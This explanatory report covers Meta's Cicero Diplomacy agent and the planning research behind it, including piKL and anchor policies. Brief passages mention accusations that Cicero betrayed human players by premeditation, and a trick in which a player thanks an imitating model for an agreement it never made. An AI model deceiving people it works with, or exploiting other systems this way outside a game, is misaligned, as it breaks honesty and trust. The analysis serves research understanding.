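# Meta's Cicero and strategic play against humans with a small language model

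## The game of Diplomacy and the question Cicero raises

Cicero is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. Meta entered it anonymously in an online league in the late summer and autumn of 2022, where it scored about twice the average of its human opponents. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, described the system in *Science* that December.

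People still discuss Cicero, a 2022 system, because of how it played, not just because it did well in one league. It needed help from people who were free to refuse, and it asked for that help in ordinary English. The language model that wrote its messages was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. Its makers reported that it dealt mostly honestly with other players, but researchers outside Meta later accused it of planned betrayal.

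### How the game works

Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary (which players call Austria), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Each centre lets its owner keep one unit, either an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves twelve unowned. The first player to hold 18, a majority, wins outright. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the draw for countries at the start is the only element of chance.

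A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. In each turn, players first talk, usually in private groups of two or three. Then they secretly write one order for each of their units, and all seven players reveal their orders together. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. After the autumn turn, players recount their centres and build or remove units to match.

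Players have to talk to each other because of the support order. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a region, so a unit that attacks another alone fails. A second unit can give up its own move to add its strength to the attack, which then succeeds by two to one. The supporting unit may belong to a different player.

The sample game in the rulebook has a good case of this, in the autumn of 1902. Turkey wants Rumania, a supply centre where a Russian fleet is sitting. A Turkish army attacks from Bulgaria with the support of a Turkish fleet in the Black Sea. Russia has told its armies in Sevastopol and Galicia to support the defence. One more rule matters here: an attack on a supporting unit normally cancels its support, even if the attack itself fails. Adding the orders one at a time gives this count:

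| Orders taken into account | Turkish attack | Russian defence |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey attacks from Bulgaria with Black Sea support; Sevastopol and Galicia support Rumania | 2 | 3 |
| A Turkish army in Armenia attacks Sevastopol | 2 | 2 |
| An Austrian army in Serbia supports the Turkish attack | 3 | 2 |
| An Austrian army in Vienna attacks Galicia | 3 | 1 |

Without help, Turkey can get only as far as the second line, a standoff in which nobody moves, because it has no other unit near enough to add. Either of the Austrian orders would be enough for Turkey's attack to succeed, and in the sample game Austria gives both. The Russian fleet has no free region to retreat to, so it leaves the board.

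If Austria had instead promised all this and then written different orders, the Turkish player would have found out only when everyone's orders were revealed. The attack would have failed, and a second Turkish army, ordered into Bulgaria behind the first, would have been stuck too. An order to support a move has to name the exact move, so an attack fails in the same way when two players agree to work together but muddle the details.

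The rules don't penalise broken promises. Players may say whatever they like during the talks, and even written agreements don't bind them. The rulebook treats lying as routine. In its example of how one stationary unit can block a queue of others, a Russian player tells Germany that a Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to stay, so two German units can't move.

Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, gives a player's view of the same mechanics, from a game in a London café. Playing Turkey, Carter angered Russia early with a bid for Rumania, then spent about three hours holding on to the starting territories while persuading everyone else to attack the neighbours who were closing in. Good tactics alone would not have saved the position. In an earlier online game, played through written messages, Carter could compare what different players said and catch some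 of them lying, and won by staying friendly with everyone without allying with anyone.

### How the score works

Most games end before anyone reaches 18 centres, so organisers need a way to divide the credit. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give the rules for Cicero's games. Play stopped at the end of the game year 1908. A player who reached 18 centres took 100% of the score and the rest got nothing. Otherwise the players shared the score by a method called sum of squares:

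score = (own centres)² ÷ (sum of every player's centres squared)

If a game ends with the seven players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. The leader therefore scores 100/238, or 42%, the runner-up scores 27%, and the player with two centres scores less than 2%. An equal share would be 1/7, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any average score. The player with six centres holds 18% of the board but scores 15%, only just above an equal share.

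Squaring favours whoever is ahead and also affects whom the leader should attack. In this example, taking one more centre from the weakest surviving player raises the leader's score from 42% to about 47%. Taking it instead from the runner-up, who may well be the ally who helped the leader get ahead, raises the score to nearly 50%.

### Some terms from machine learning

A *language model* is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, a word or part of a word, from what came before. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and it produces sentences by predicting one piece after another. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually measure a model's size by counting them. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives examples of small language models with about 1 billion to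 4 billion parameters. Cicero's language model falls in the middle of that range. Meta's (2022) announcement of Cicero listed OPT-175B among the language models of the day, and that model had 175 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as Cicero's.

A program that writes fluent English still needs a way to choose its moves. Game-playing agents use a policy and a value function for this. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action a player might take in a given position, perhaps 60% that Russia defends Rumania and 30% that it attacks Turkey. It can describe what the agent will do or what the agent expects another player to do. An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders, one for each unit. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, cite an average of 26 valid orders per unit, which gives a player with ten units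 roughly 140 trillion possible actions, too many for a program to check one by one.

A *value function* is a trained network that estimates each player's final score from a given position. In the agent that Gray and colleagues built to play Diplomacy without talking, the estimates for the seven players always added up to one, as the real scores do. A program with a value function can compare two moves by the positions they lead to, without playing the game out to the end each time.

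*Self-play* is a way to train both. The agent plays games, often millions, against copies of itself and adjusts its policy and its estimates based on the results. This requires only the rules and a lot of computing, not human examples.

The computing comes in two kinds. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training run, the largest known at the time, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Inference compute* is what a finished model uses while it runs, including for writing messages and for any planning the agent does before it moves. A small model that took little compute to train may still use a great deal each turn if a planner calls it thousands of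 times.

### Why Diplomacy is unlike chess or poker

Chess, Go and two-handed poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. In finite games of this type, certain self-play methods are mathematically guaranteed to converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. Bakhtin and colleagues make the stronger claim that self-play can solve any such game with enough compute and a large enough model. The agent does not have to understand its opponent. It also has no use for conversation, because believing a message that helps the sender can only hurt the receiver.

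The scores in Diplomacy also add up to a fixed total, but seven players share it, so Austria and Turkey can both do better at Russia's expense. Each has a reason to talk to the other and, up to a point, to tell the truth. Gray and colleagues call cooperation "almost essential" to victory, even though only one player can win. So an agent has to find partners, be useful enough to keep them, and allow for the chance that they will turn on it next season, because it will lose if it trusts everybody. But if Turkey trusts nobody, it stays stuck on the second line of the table above.

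Self-play from scratch had already produced superhuman poker with several players, so the number of players is not the whole explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may have worked because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. That is a guess, though a reasonable one, since poker players bluff through their bets and don't arrange joint attacks on another player.

The guarantee for self-play does not hold in games that involve cooperation. An agent that has played only with copies of itself learns what works with those copies, and it may settle on habits that human players find baffling or hostile. Similarly, someone who learned to drive alone on an island could use either side of the road, but that habit might be wrong on the mainland. Language makes the problem worse. In earlier experiments, agents that learned to negotiate through self-play did well at their task,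 but in a language no human could read. Bakhtin and colleagues say that even unlimited compute would not fix the mismatch. An agent needs evidence of how people behave, which Cicero got from records of human games.

### Two questions

The dispute over Cicero is about whether it deceived people and whether Meta described its behaviour correctly. Lying is legal in Diplomacy, so Cicero is not accused of cheating. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it was speaking to, and Meta's project page presented honesty as one of its strengths. That is less odd than it sounds for a game known for lying, since some in the competitive scene believe elite players can win without it, according to Carter.

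How often a player deceives others depends on what counts as deception. A *broken commitment* is any stated or agreed move that the speaker then does not make, whatever the reason. *Premeditated deception* is narrower. It is a promise that the speaker already plans to break when making it. The two look the same on the board. If Austria promises to support Turkey into Rumania and the support never comes, Austria may have been lying from the start, may have had a better offer from Russia ten minutes later, or may have written the order down wrong. With a human player, there is often no way to tell. Cicero computed its planned moves separately from its messages, so its messages can at least be compared with those plans.

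The other question is whether strategic skill with people takes little computing, as it might if a model with 2.7 billion parameters could talk experienced players into helping it and finish well ahead of them. The answer matters outside board games because rules that single out AI systems by their training compute assume that worrying abilities belong to large systems. The parameter count describes only the part of Cicero that wrote messages. Cicero also had a planner, with its own networks trained through self-play, and it used further compute during every negotiation. It had many human games to learn from, the game has 34 supply centres and four kinds of order, and Meta said that Cicero could do nothing except play Diplomacy. How much its small size counts as evidence depends on how much of its skill came from these other sources, and on whether anyone could supply their equivalent for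 a negotiation outside the game.

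## Planning agents that played without talking, 2019 to 2022

The planner that chose Cicero's moves came out of about three years of work on no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat Diplomacy, a variant in which players submit moves but cannot send messages. It let researchers study the game's strategy before they had a program that could hold a conversation about it.

Players still need partners in this version, and they signal to each other through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a player can offer an alliance by supporting someone else's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, where no unit can go. In human games without messages, 14.7% of support orders went to another player's unit, about the same as in games with private messages (14.4%). But only 7.7% of those supports changed the result of an attack or a defence,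 compared with 23.6% when players could talk.

### Imitating human games

Earlier Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. Paquette and colleagues instead tried *behavioural cloning*, which means training a model to imitate humans by predicting what they did. Their agent, DipNet, learned from 156,468 games people had played online. Players could send messages in most of those games, but the dataset contained only their moves.

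DipNet takes in the current position and the orders from the previous movement turn, which give some idea of who is working with whom. Its network passes information between neighbouring regions, then writes the orders one at a time, working across the map so that nearby units get their orders in close succession. Each order depends on the ones before it, which matters most for supports because they have to match another unit's order.

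Given the orders a human had already written for a turn, DipNet predicted the next one correctly 61.3% of the time. An untrained network that could choose only legal orders was right 6.6% of the time. DipNet predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly in 23.5% of cases.

Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet only against other programs. One DipNet playing six copies of Albert, the best rule-based agent, won 28.9% of its games outright, while one Albert playing six DipNets won 5.8%. Imitation alone was therefore enough to beat an agent built on years of handwritten rules, though later tests showed that such agents were weak by human standards.

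The same researchers also tried improving DipNet through self-play. The new version had about the same rating as the old one, but the share of its supports that went to other players rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, and the share of those that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

### Adding search to imitation

An imitator plays the move that people usually play, even when a moment's calculation would show that the move is bad. Gray and colleagues added the calculation. They first trained an improved imitation network, which they called the blueprint, on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. Their agent, SearchBot, then planned each turn as follows:

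1. For each of the seven players, it lists the complete actions that the blueprint considers most likely, usually five for every unit the player has. A player with ten units gets 50 candidates instead of 140 trillion.
2. It picks one candidate for each player and works out the position that results. It plays on for another two or three movement turns using the blueprint, then asks the value function for everyone's expected score.
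3. For each candidate, it keeps a running total of *regret*, which is how much better the player would have done with that action than with its current mix of actions. Actions with more positive regret get a higher probability in the next round.
4. It repeats this between 256 and 4,096 times, then plays an action from the policy it has reached for itself.

Poker programs had already used this method, called regret matching. SearchBot typically took 2 to 20 minutes per turn on one graphics processor and eight CPU cores, so inference compute provided much of its strength.

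Search more than doubled the score against six DipNets, from 20.2% for the blueprint alone to 51.1% for SearchBot. In 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, SearchBot scored 26.6%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Most of those games divided draws equally among the survivors. Under the sum-of-squares system later used for Cicero, SearchBot would have scored 30.9%.

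Gray and colleagues also tested whether a strong player could learn to beat the agent over repeated games. They invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had come first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play alone against six copies of each agent, for a total of 35 games per agent. The humans scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They met the agents in that order, so any practice should have helped them most against SearchBot. However, playing against six identical programs is an unusual form of Diplomacy, and the results don't show how well an agent would cooperate with six people.

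Gray and colleagues also made a comparison that later became important for Cicero. They built an agent that assumed everyone else would follow the blueprint exactly and chose the best reply to that. It scored 69.3% against six blueprints, well above SearchBot's 52.7%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots, less than an equal share among the seven players. A plan that relies on opponents making the predicted mistakes works badly when they don't make them.

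### Self-play from scratch

SearchBot still learned to play from human games, which contain plenty of bad play. Self-play offered a way past that limit. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, had already used a form of it designed to limit drift from human habits. Their agent was stronger than agents that only imitated humans but weaker than agents that searched during play.

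In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. Its policy and value networks started with random weights. On each turn of a training game, the policy network generated candidate actions for every player, and the value network estimated the value of the resulting positions. Regret matching used these estimates to search for an *equilibrium* among the candidates, meaning a set of policies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing alone. Training then adjusted the policy network towards the equilibrium and the value network towards the scores it implied.

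The number of possible actions made this hard. In one position, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge a French unit and spoil an otherwise strong French position, and a random guess would find one about once in a million tries. DORA looked for such actions by taking a good one, changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, and checking whether the result was better.

The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which uses the full map and the normal rules. Top human players of the variant could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the scored games. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for chance, and won all 13 of its games as Austria.

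With seven players the results were very different. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, so DORA was not simply the weaker agent. The researchers then repeated the training from a different random start and mixed the two resulting agents. A single copy of one agent scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and 3.2% when the roles were reversed, so even agents trained by the same method could not work together.

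### Why self-play breaks down among several people

In two-player zero-sum games, self-play that reaches an equilibrium produces a policy with a guaranteed minimum expected score against any opponent. At an equilibrium, neither player can raise their own expected score by changing policy alone. Because the two scores always add up to the same total, an opponent who departs from the equilibrium cannot lower the agent's expected score either. The guarantee therefore holds against opponents who play nothing like the agent, whichever equilibrium the training found.

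With seven players, the argument from a fixed total no longer works, because a player who departs from the equilibrium can hurt both themselves and the agent while another player gains.

For example, suppose Russia holds a region with one unsupported unit, and Austria and Turkey each have one unit next to it. They can take the region together, but only if one attacks and the other supports:

| | Turkey attacks | Turkey supports |
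|---|---|---|
| Austria attacks | Fails | Succeeds |
| Austria supports | Succeeds | Nothing happens |

If Austria and Turkey each care only about weakening Russia, it is an equilibrium for either one to attack with the other's support. Self-play might settle on the equilibrium in which Turkey attacks, and copies of the agent would then cooperate perfectly. But if people playing Austria usually attack and expect Turkish support, the same agent playing Turkey will attack instead of supporting them, and Russia will keep the region each time.

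A real game has many choices like this, including which neighbour to befriend and how to respond to an attack. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues later entered DORA in a tournament with people, where it scored 13%, and asked three expert players to review its games (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). One noticed that DORA made sensible offers of support but misjudged what humans were likely to do, and in particular did not allow for vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it seemed to keep expecting Russia not to attack. Another expert said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it.

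An obvious remedy is to start self-play from networks that already imitate humans. In the DORA experiments, an agent of this kind scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, a big improvement. But to get this result, the researchers had to stop training early and never update the network that proposed moves during the training games. When they let both networks keep learning, self-play gradually made them play less like humans. The training therefore needed more than a human starting point; it needed something to keep pulling the agent back towards human habits.

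### Planning that stays close to human play

The method that did this, called piKL, came from research on a different weakness. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that programs imitating strong players tend to play worse than those players. In chess, a network trained to predict the moves of players rated from 1900 to 1999 played below that level at all but the fastest speeds. In Go, programs imitating top experts and masters had reached only a middling expert level.

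A plausible reason is that good players look ahead, while a network that copies their moves in one step does not. If so, adding some search should make an imitator both stronger and more like the people it copies. This held up to a point in chess and Go. A modest search that stayed close to the network's own preferences raised its accuracy in predicting moves by chess players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but some of the searching agents also won more than 90% of their games against the same network without search.

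For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues wrote this idea into the goal that each player pursues in the planner. Each player i has an *anchor policy* τ, which is the human-imitating policy, and tries to maximise:

U = u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the policy the player chooses, u(π) is the score it can expect from that policy given what the others do, and λ is the *anchor strength*, which sets how heavily departures from the anchor are penalised. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

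KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) ÷ τ(a)), summed over all actions a

It is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as the player puts more weight on actions that humans rarely choose.

To find the best policy, hold the other players' policies fixed and write Q(a) for the expected score of action a. The player then maximises Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) ÷ τ(a)), with probabilities that add up to one. At the maximum, moving a tiny bit of probability from one action to another cannot change the total. This means that the quantity

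Q(a) − λ log(π(a) ÷ τ(a))

must be the same for every action. Call it c and solve for π(a), and the result is π(a) = τ(a) × exp((Q(a) − c) ÷ λ). The part with c is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

piKL multiplies how often humans play a move by a factor that grows with how good the move is.

Suppose a player has two reasonable moves. Humans choose the usual one 80% of the time, and it leads to an expected score of 0.10, or 10% of the total. They choose the other 20% of the time, and it leads to 0.15. The formula gives:

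| | Usual move | Rarer, better move |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected score | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Weight when λ = 0.1 | 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 | 0.2 × e¹·⁵ = 0.90 |
| Probability when λ = 0.1 | 71% | 29% |
| Weight when λ = 0.01 | 0.8 × e¹⁰ ≈ 17,600 | 0.2 × e¹⁵ ≈ 653,800 |
| Probability when λ = 0.01 | 3% | 97% |

λ can be read as the extra expected score that multiplies a move's odds by e (about 2.7). The better move is worth 0.05 more. When λ is 0.1, that is half of λ, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 and the move humans favor is still more likely. When λ is 0.01, it is five times λ, and the odds rise by a factor of 148. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.036. A very large λ produces plain imitation, and a λ close to zero produces play based only on the score. However small λ gets, a move with an anchor probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

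An action's expected score depends on what the other players do, and piKL assumes that they are planning too, so it works in rounds. In each round, it calculates every action's expected score against the other players' average policies so far, applies the formula, and averages the resulting policy with those from all earlier rounds, weighting each round equally. Jacob and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure converges to an equilibrium in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy, once the penalty for departing from the anchor is counted.

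The anchor also helps with the problem of Austria and Turkey. If the records show that Austria usually attacks in such positions and Turkey usually supports, the planner starts by predicting those moves, and neither player has a reason to do otherwise. In Jacob and colleagues' tests on dialogue-free Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played substantially better.

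### Treating opponents as a mix of types

Using a single λ amounts to assuming that everyone calculates equally carefully, which is clearly not true of people playing online. In their 2022 work on dialogue-free play, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values, in a version called DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"). In each round, the planner randomly draws a λ for each player from this range and uses it in the formula.

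Bakhtin and colleagues suggest thinking of each value of λ as a type of player. A player with a high λ does what people usually do, even when another move would be better, while one with a low λ works out the best move and plays it. Each player's type is unknown, so the planner prepares for a mixture of types.

The two-move example shows how this differs from using one intermediate λ. If half the players have a λ of 0.1 and half have 0.01, the better move is played (29% + 97%) ÷ 2, or about 63%, of the time. A single λ of about 0.026 would give the same figure. Suppose the better move is worth 0.30 instead of 0.15, so that the usual move is a serious blunder. The single λ predicts that only about 0.2% of players will blunder. The mixture predicts about 18%, because half the players still mostly follow habit. People do sometimes make terrible moves, and a planner that treats such moves as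 nearly impossible will miss chances to profit from them.

The agent does not have to use the same λ for itself. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent modelled everyone with values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, but chose its own moves with 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of one thousandth of the total score multiplies the odds of a move by about 22,000. So the agent expected the others to play more or less like humans while it tried to get the best score for itself. It used higher λ values on the first turn to make its openings more varied and human-like.

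*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a similar approach. It uses a range of λ values to represent people of different skill, then trains an agent in a second stage to respond well to them. The anchor is again always the original policy trained to imitate human data, which stops the final policy from drifting.

Cicero used six values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3, and a λ of 0.003 when it chose its own move. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they raised the six values in positions where the outcome was very uncertain, because human players seemed less sensitive to small differences between moves there. They call this an informal observation, and the adjustment was based more on tuning than on theory. On the first turn, they multiplied all the values by ten to get a natural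 variety of openings.

### Diplodocus plays against people

Bakhtin and colleagues then used the anchored planner in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. The training was much like DORA's, but DiL-piKL replaced regret matching, and the anchor stayed fixed throughout. The agent's value function learned what a position is worth when the game continues among players who act roughly like humans but make fewer blunders. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1, which kept it closer to human play.

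The researchers tested both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans. The humans knew that one player was an AI but not which, and the organisers paid them by the hour so that they had less reason to collude. DORA also took part, as did BRBot, an agent trained to give the best reply to plain imitators. Each agent played 50 games, with these results:

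| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating system that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the country each player drew. The human in second place averaged 25% over 13 games.

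The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with the error margins, and it is the best evidence from games with people that human data was what had been missing. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the results do not prove Diplodocus better than the best humans. The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the tournament's first 80 or so games too early.

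The gap was wider in games among programs, of which the researchers could run thousands. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%, each with an error of about one percentage point. But five of the eight opposing agents also used DiL-piKL, which may have made them unusually easy for Diplodocus to predict.

Diplodocus's 27% and SearchBot's 26.6% come from different groups of players under different scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't show how much the agents improved in two years. In the games among programs, SearchBot scored 7%.

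The three experts who reviewed DORA also reviewed the other agents, without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. But one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. The first expert had doubts about Diplodocus-High, which seemed to put little effort into cooperation. This expert wrote that many great players of the silent game do the same, "but it will not hold up in press games", where players exchange messages.

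### How Cicero's networks learned without dialogue

Cicero was going to play games with messages, and messages change what a position is worth. Two neighbours who can privately agree on the details of an attack are more dangerous than two who have to guess each other's moves, so a value function trained on games without messages would underestimate the threat they pose.

One option was to learn the values from human games with messages. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, these games provided only about 100,000 final results, and the result is a very unreliable guide to who was ahead halfway through a game. Self-play can produce as many positions as the available computing power allows, but writing imaginary conversations for every turn of every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

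The researchers left out the conversations but kept their effects, since agreements between players show up in the moves. Suppose that Germany and France often plan an attack together in a certain position. France moves to Ruhr half the time and to Munich the other half, always with German support. A network that imitates each player separately learns that France picks each region half the time and that Germany supports each half the time. It therefore predicts a mismatch in half of all cases, although the records contain none. A network that learns both players' moves together predicts that they always match, even without access to the messages.

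Cicero's self-play therefore used a *joint* anchor policy, which gives a probability for the moves of all seven players at once. The formula has the same shape as before, except that a now stands for everyone's actions together:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) ÷ λ), summed over the players i

Bakhtin and colleagues named this method CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared". They could not run it in full because 35 candidate actions for each of seven players make more than 64 billion combinations. Instead, the program drew combinations as if the players had decided independently, then weighted each one by its probability under the joint anchor divided by its probability under the separate anchors. In the example above, each matching pair has a joint probability of 1/2 and a separate probability of 1/4, so it gets a weight of 2. Each mismatched pair gets a weight of 0.

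On each turn of a self-play game during training, the program estimated this improved joint policy, using a λ of 0.03, and the scores it would lead to. It used those estimates to adjust the policy and value networks, then chose a set of moves from the improved policy. The anchor, which never changed, came from human games both with and without messages, but the network took the type of game as an input, and the researchers set it to the type with messages for self-play.

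The networks were small. Each took in the position, the recent orders and, optionally, some orders to assume for certain players. Each had 10 blocks of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, with a width of 224, so it described each region with 224 numbers. The policy network then predicted the remaining orders for all seven players, and the value network predicted their final scores. Bakhtin and colleagues had used a network with the same number of blocks and the same width in the DORA experiments. It had 12.4 million parameters, less than half of one per cent of the 2.7 billion in Cicero's language model.

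To see whether the joint anchor had helped, the researchers gave the same planning agent four different value functions and had it play against six agents that imitated humans and coordinated their moves. The agent scored 55 with the value function from Cicero's training and 47 with the one from Diplodocus's method, which assumes that players act independently. It scored 45 and 46 with two value functions that came from imitation without self-play. The error on each score was just under one point.

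The order changed against a population of agents that planned separately. The Diplodocus method scored 26 and Cicero's scored 22, as one would expect if Cicero's value function had learned to assume agreements that these opponents never made. All of these opponents were programs, because running so many tests with people was impractical. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the version that assumes coordination because people who can talk coordinate. But the two networks could only estimate what players in general tend to agree on. To plan around what Austria had promised Turkey that turn, Cicero needed an anchor policy that took the conversation into account.

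## How Cicero tied its messages to its plans

During a game, Cicero's anchor policy came from a language model that read the player's conversations. A separate model wrote the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues started with BART-large, a smaller language model, and trained it to predict messages in human games of Diplomacy, then to predict the orders that players submitted after they finished talking. The model takes the board, the recent orders and the conversations as text and writes out orders as text. Players see only their own conversations, so the model predicts all seven players' orders from what one of them has seen.

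### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of the difference this makes. Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It has just proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Cicero's plan depends on which of three replies England sends:

| England's reply | Cicero's prediction and plan |
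|---|---|
| Yes, England will leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea 85% of the time. France moves its fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. |
| No, France has been fighting England all game and England can't trust it | England will attack about 90% of the time. France attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. |
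| Yes, but only if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make France too vulnerable. France moves its fleet back but keeps its armies on the coast. |

An agent that ignored messages would have made the same plan in all three cases, and an agent that trusted them completely would have given up Kiel and Holland. The researchers chose this position to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often Cicero judged such offers correctly.

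Each time Cicero sent or received a message, it predicted what everyone would do, chose its own move, wrote candidate messages based on that plan and threw out the bad ones. When the time for talking ran out, it submitted its latest planned move.

### Predicting each player's moves

The planner needed a short list of moves, so Cicero drew 30 complete sets of orders for each player from the anchor policy. That model was slow to run and could miss unusual moves that were better than the ones people normally play. Cicero therefore drew up to 1,024 more sets from the faster policy network, which had learned through self-play without dialogue, and kept the 30 to which that network gave the highest probability. Of these 60 sets, it used the 35 that the anchor policy rated highest.

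Moves that other players suggested could also get onto the list. In a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, a Cicero team member using the team's account, MetaAI_Official, explained that Cicero would evaluate an unexpected suggestion when planning and play it if it was good.

Diplodocus, the earlier agent for dialogue-free Diplomacy, had planned for all seven players at once. With private conversations, this would let players respond to things they could not know. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France should not be able to prepare for it. Cicero therefore ran piKL, the method that trades expected score against closeness to the anchor policy, with one other player at a time. For France and England, the calculation goes like this:

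1. The anchor policy gives starting probabilities for both countries' moves, based on their conversation, the board and the recent orders.
2. In each round, the planner draws an anchor strength λ for each of the two countries, and then a move for each from its current policy.
3. The self-play policy fills in moves for the other five players that fit with those two.
4. The value function estimates what the resulting position is worth to France and to England, and the planner uses these estimates to update both policies.
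5. After 256 rounds, Cicero keeps England's policy as its prediction of what England will do.

Cicero then did the same with each of the other five players. France's starting probabilities also came from the conversation, so each calculation included an estimate of what the other player expected France to do.

### Allowing for lies

An incoming message changed Cicero's anchor policy, and the planner then calculated whether the sender would gain by doing something else. Cicero therefore gave more weight to a promise that suited the sender than to one the sender would gain from breaking, though it never labelled any message true or false.

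For example, suppose England has agreed to leave the Channel, and the anchor policy now gives a 90% chance that it will leave and a 10% chance that it will attack France instead. Cicero's six values of λ stand for players who range from careful calculators (low λ) to people who mostly follow the anchor policy (high λ). Averaging the piKL formula's results over all six gives these predictions:

| Effect of attacking on England's expected score | Predicted chance that England attacks |
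|---|---|
| 2 percentage points lower | 4% |
| No difference | 10% |
| 2 percentage points higher | 47% |
| 5 percentage points higher | 60% |

With a gain of two points, the two lowest values of λ predict an attack almost every time. The three highest values put the chance between 11% and 18%, and the remaining one puts it at 46%. Even with a gain of five points, the prediction stays well below certainty because some of the imagined Englands still keep their word. (These figures hold everyone else's moves fixed and leave out the adjustment that Cicero made in uncertain positions.)

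This method accounted only for what a lie would gain on the board. The value function did not take messages as an input, and Cicero did not model how a conversation might affect its later relationship with another player. Its language models could also process only a few turns of conversation at a time. A player who had lied to Cicero years earlier in the game could therefore look as reliable as anyone else, unless the anchor policy detected signs of trouble in recent messages and orders.

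Planning also protected Cicero from a trick that works on agents that only imitate. In a position from the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero's imitation model gives about a 94% chance that England will carry an army by sea to Norway, the natural move after its opening. Russia would much prefer England to go to Belgium, and sends a message thanking England for agreeing to this, although England has not agreed to anything. The model then gives an 85% chance that England will go to Belgium.

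Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the model had confused cause and effect. In human games, people usually thank each other for agreements that exist, so the model had learned to treat thanks as evidence of an agreement. Anyone could exploit this by thanking it for an agreement it had never made. Meta AI's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), gives a similar example in which a player says they are glad the agent agreed to move its unit out of Paris. An agent that only imitates might then leave Paris, even if this is an obvious blunder.

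A planner can catch the mistake by comparing the positions that the two moves lead to. Bakhtin and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit when they write that Cicero's planning eliminates the weakness, because the rule for choosing Cicero's move still gave the anchor policy some influence.

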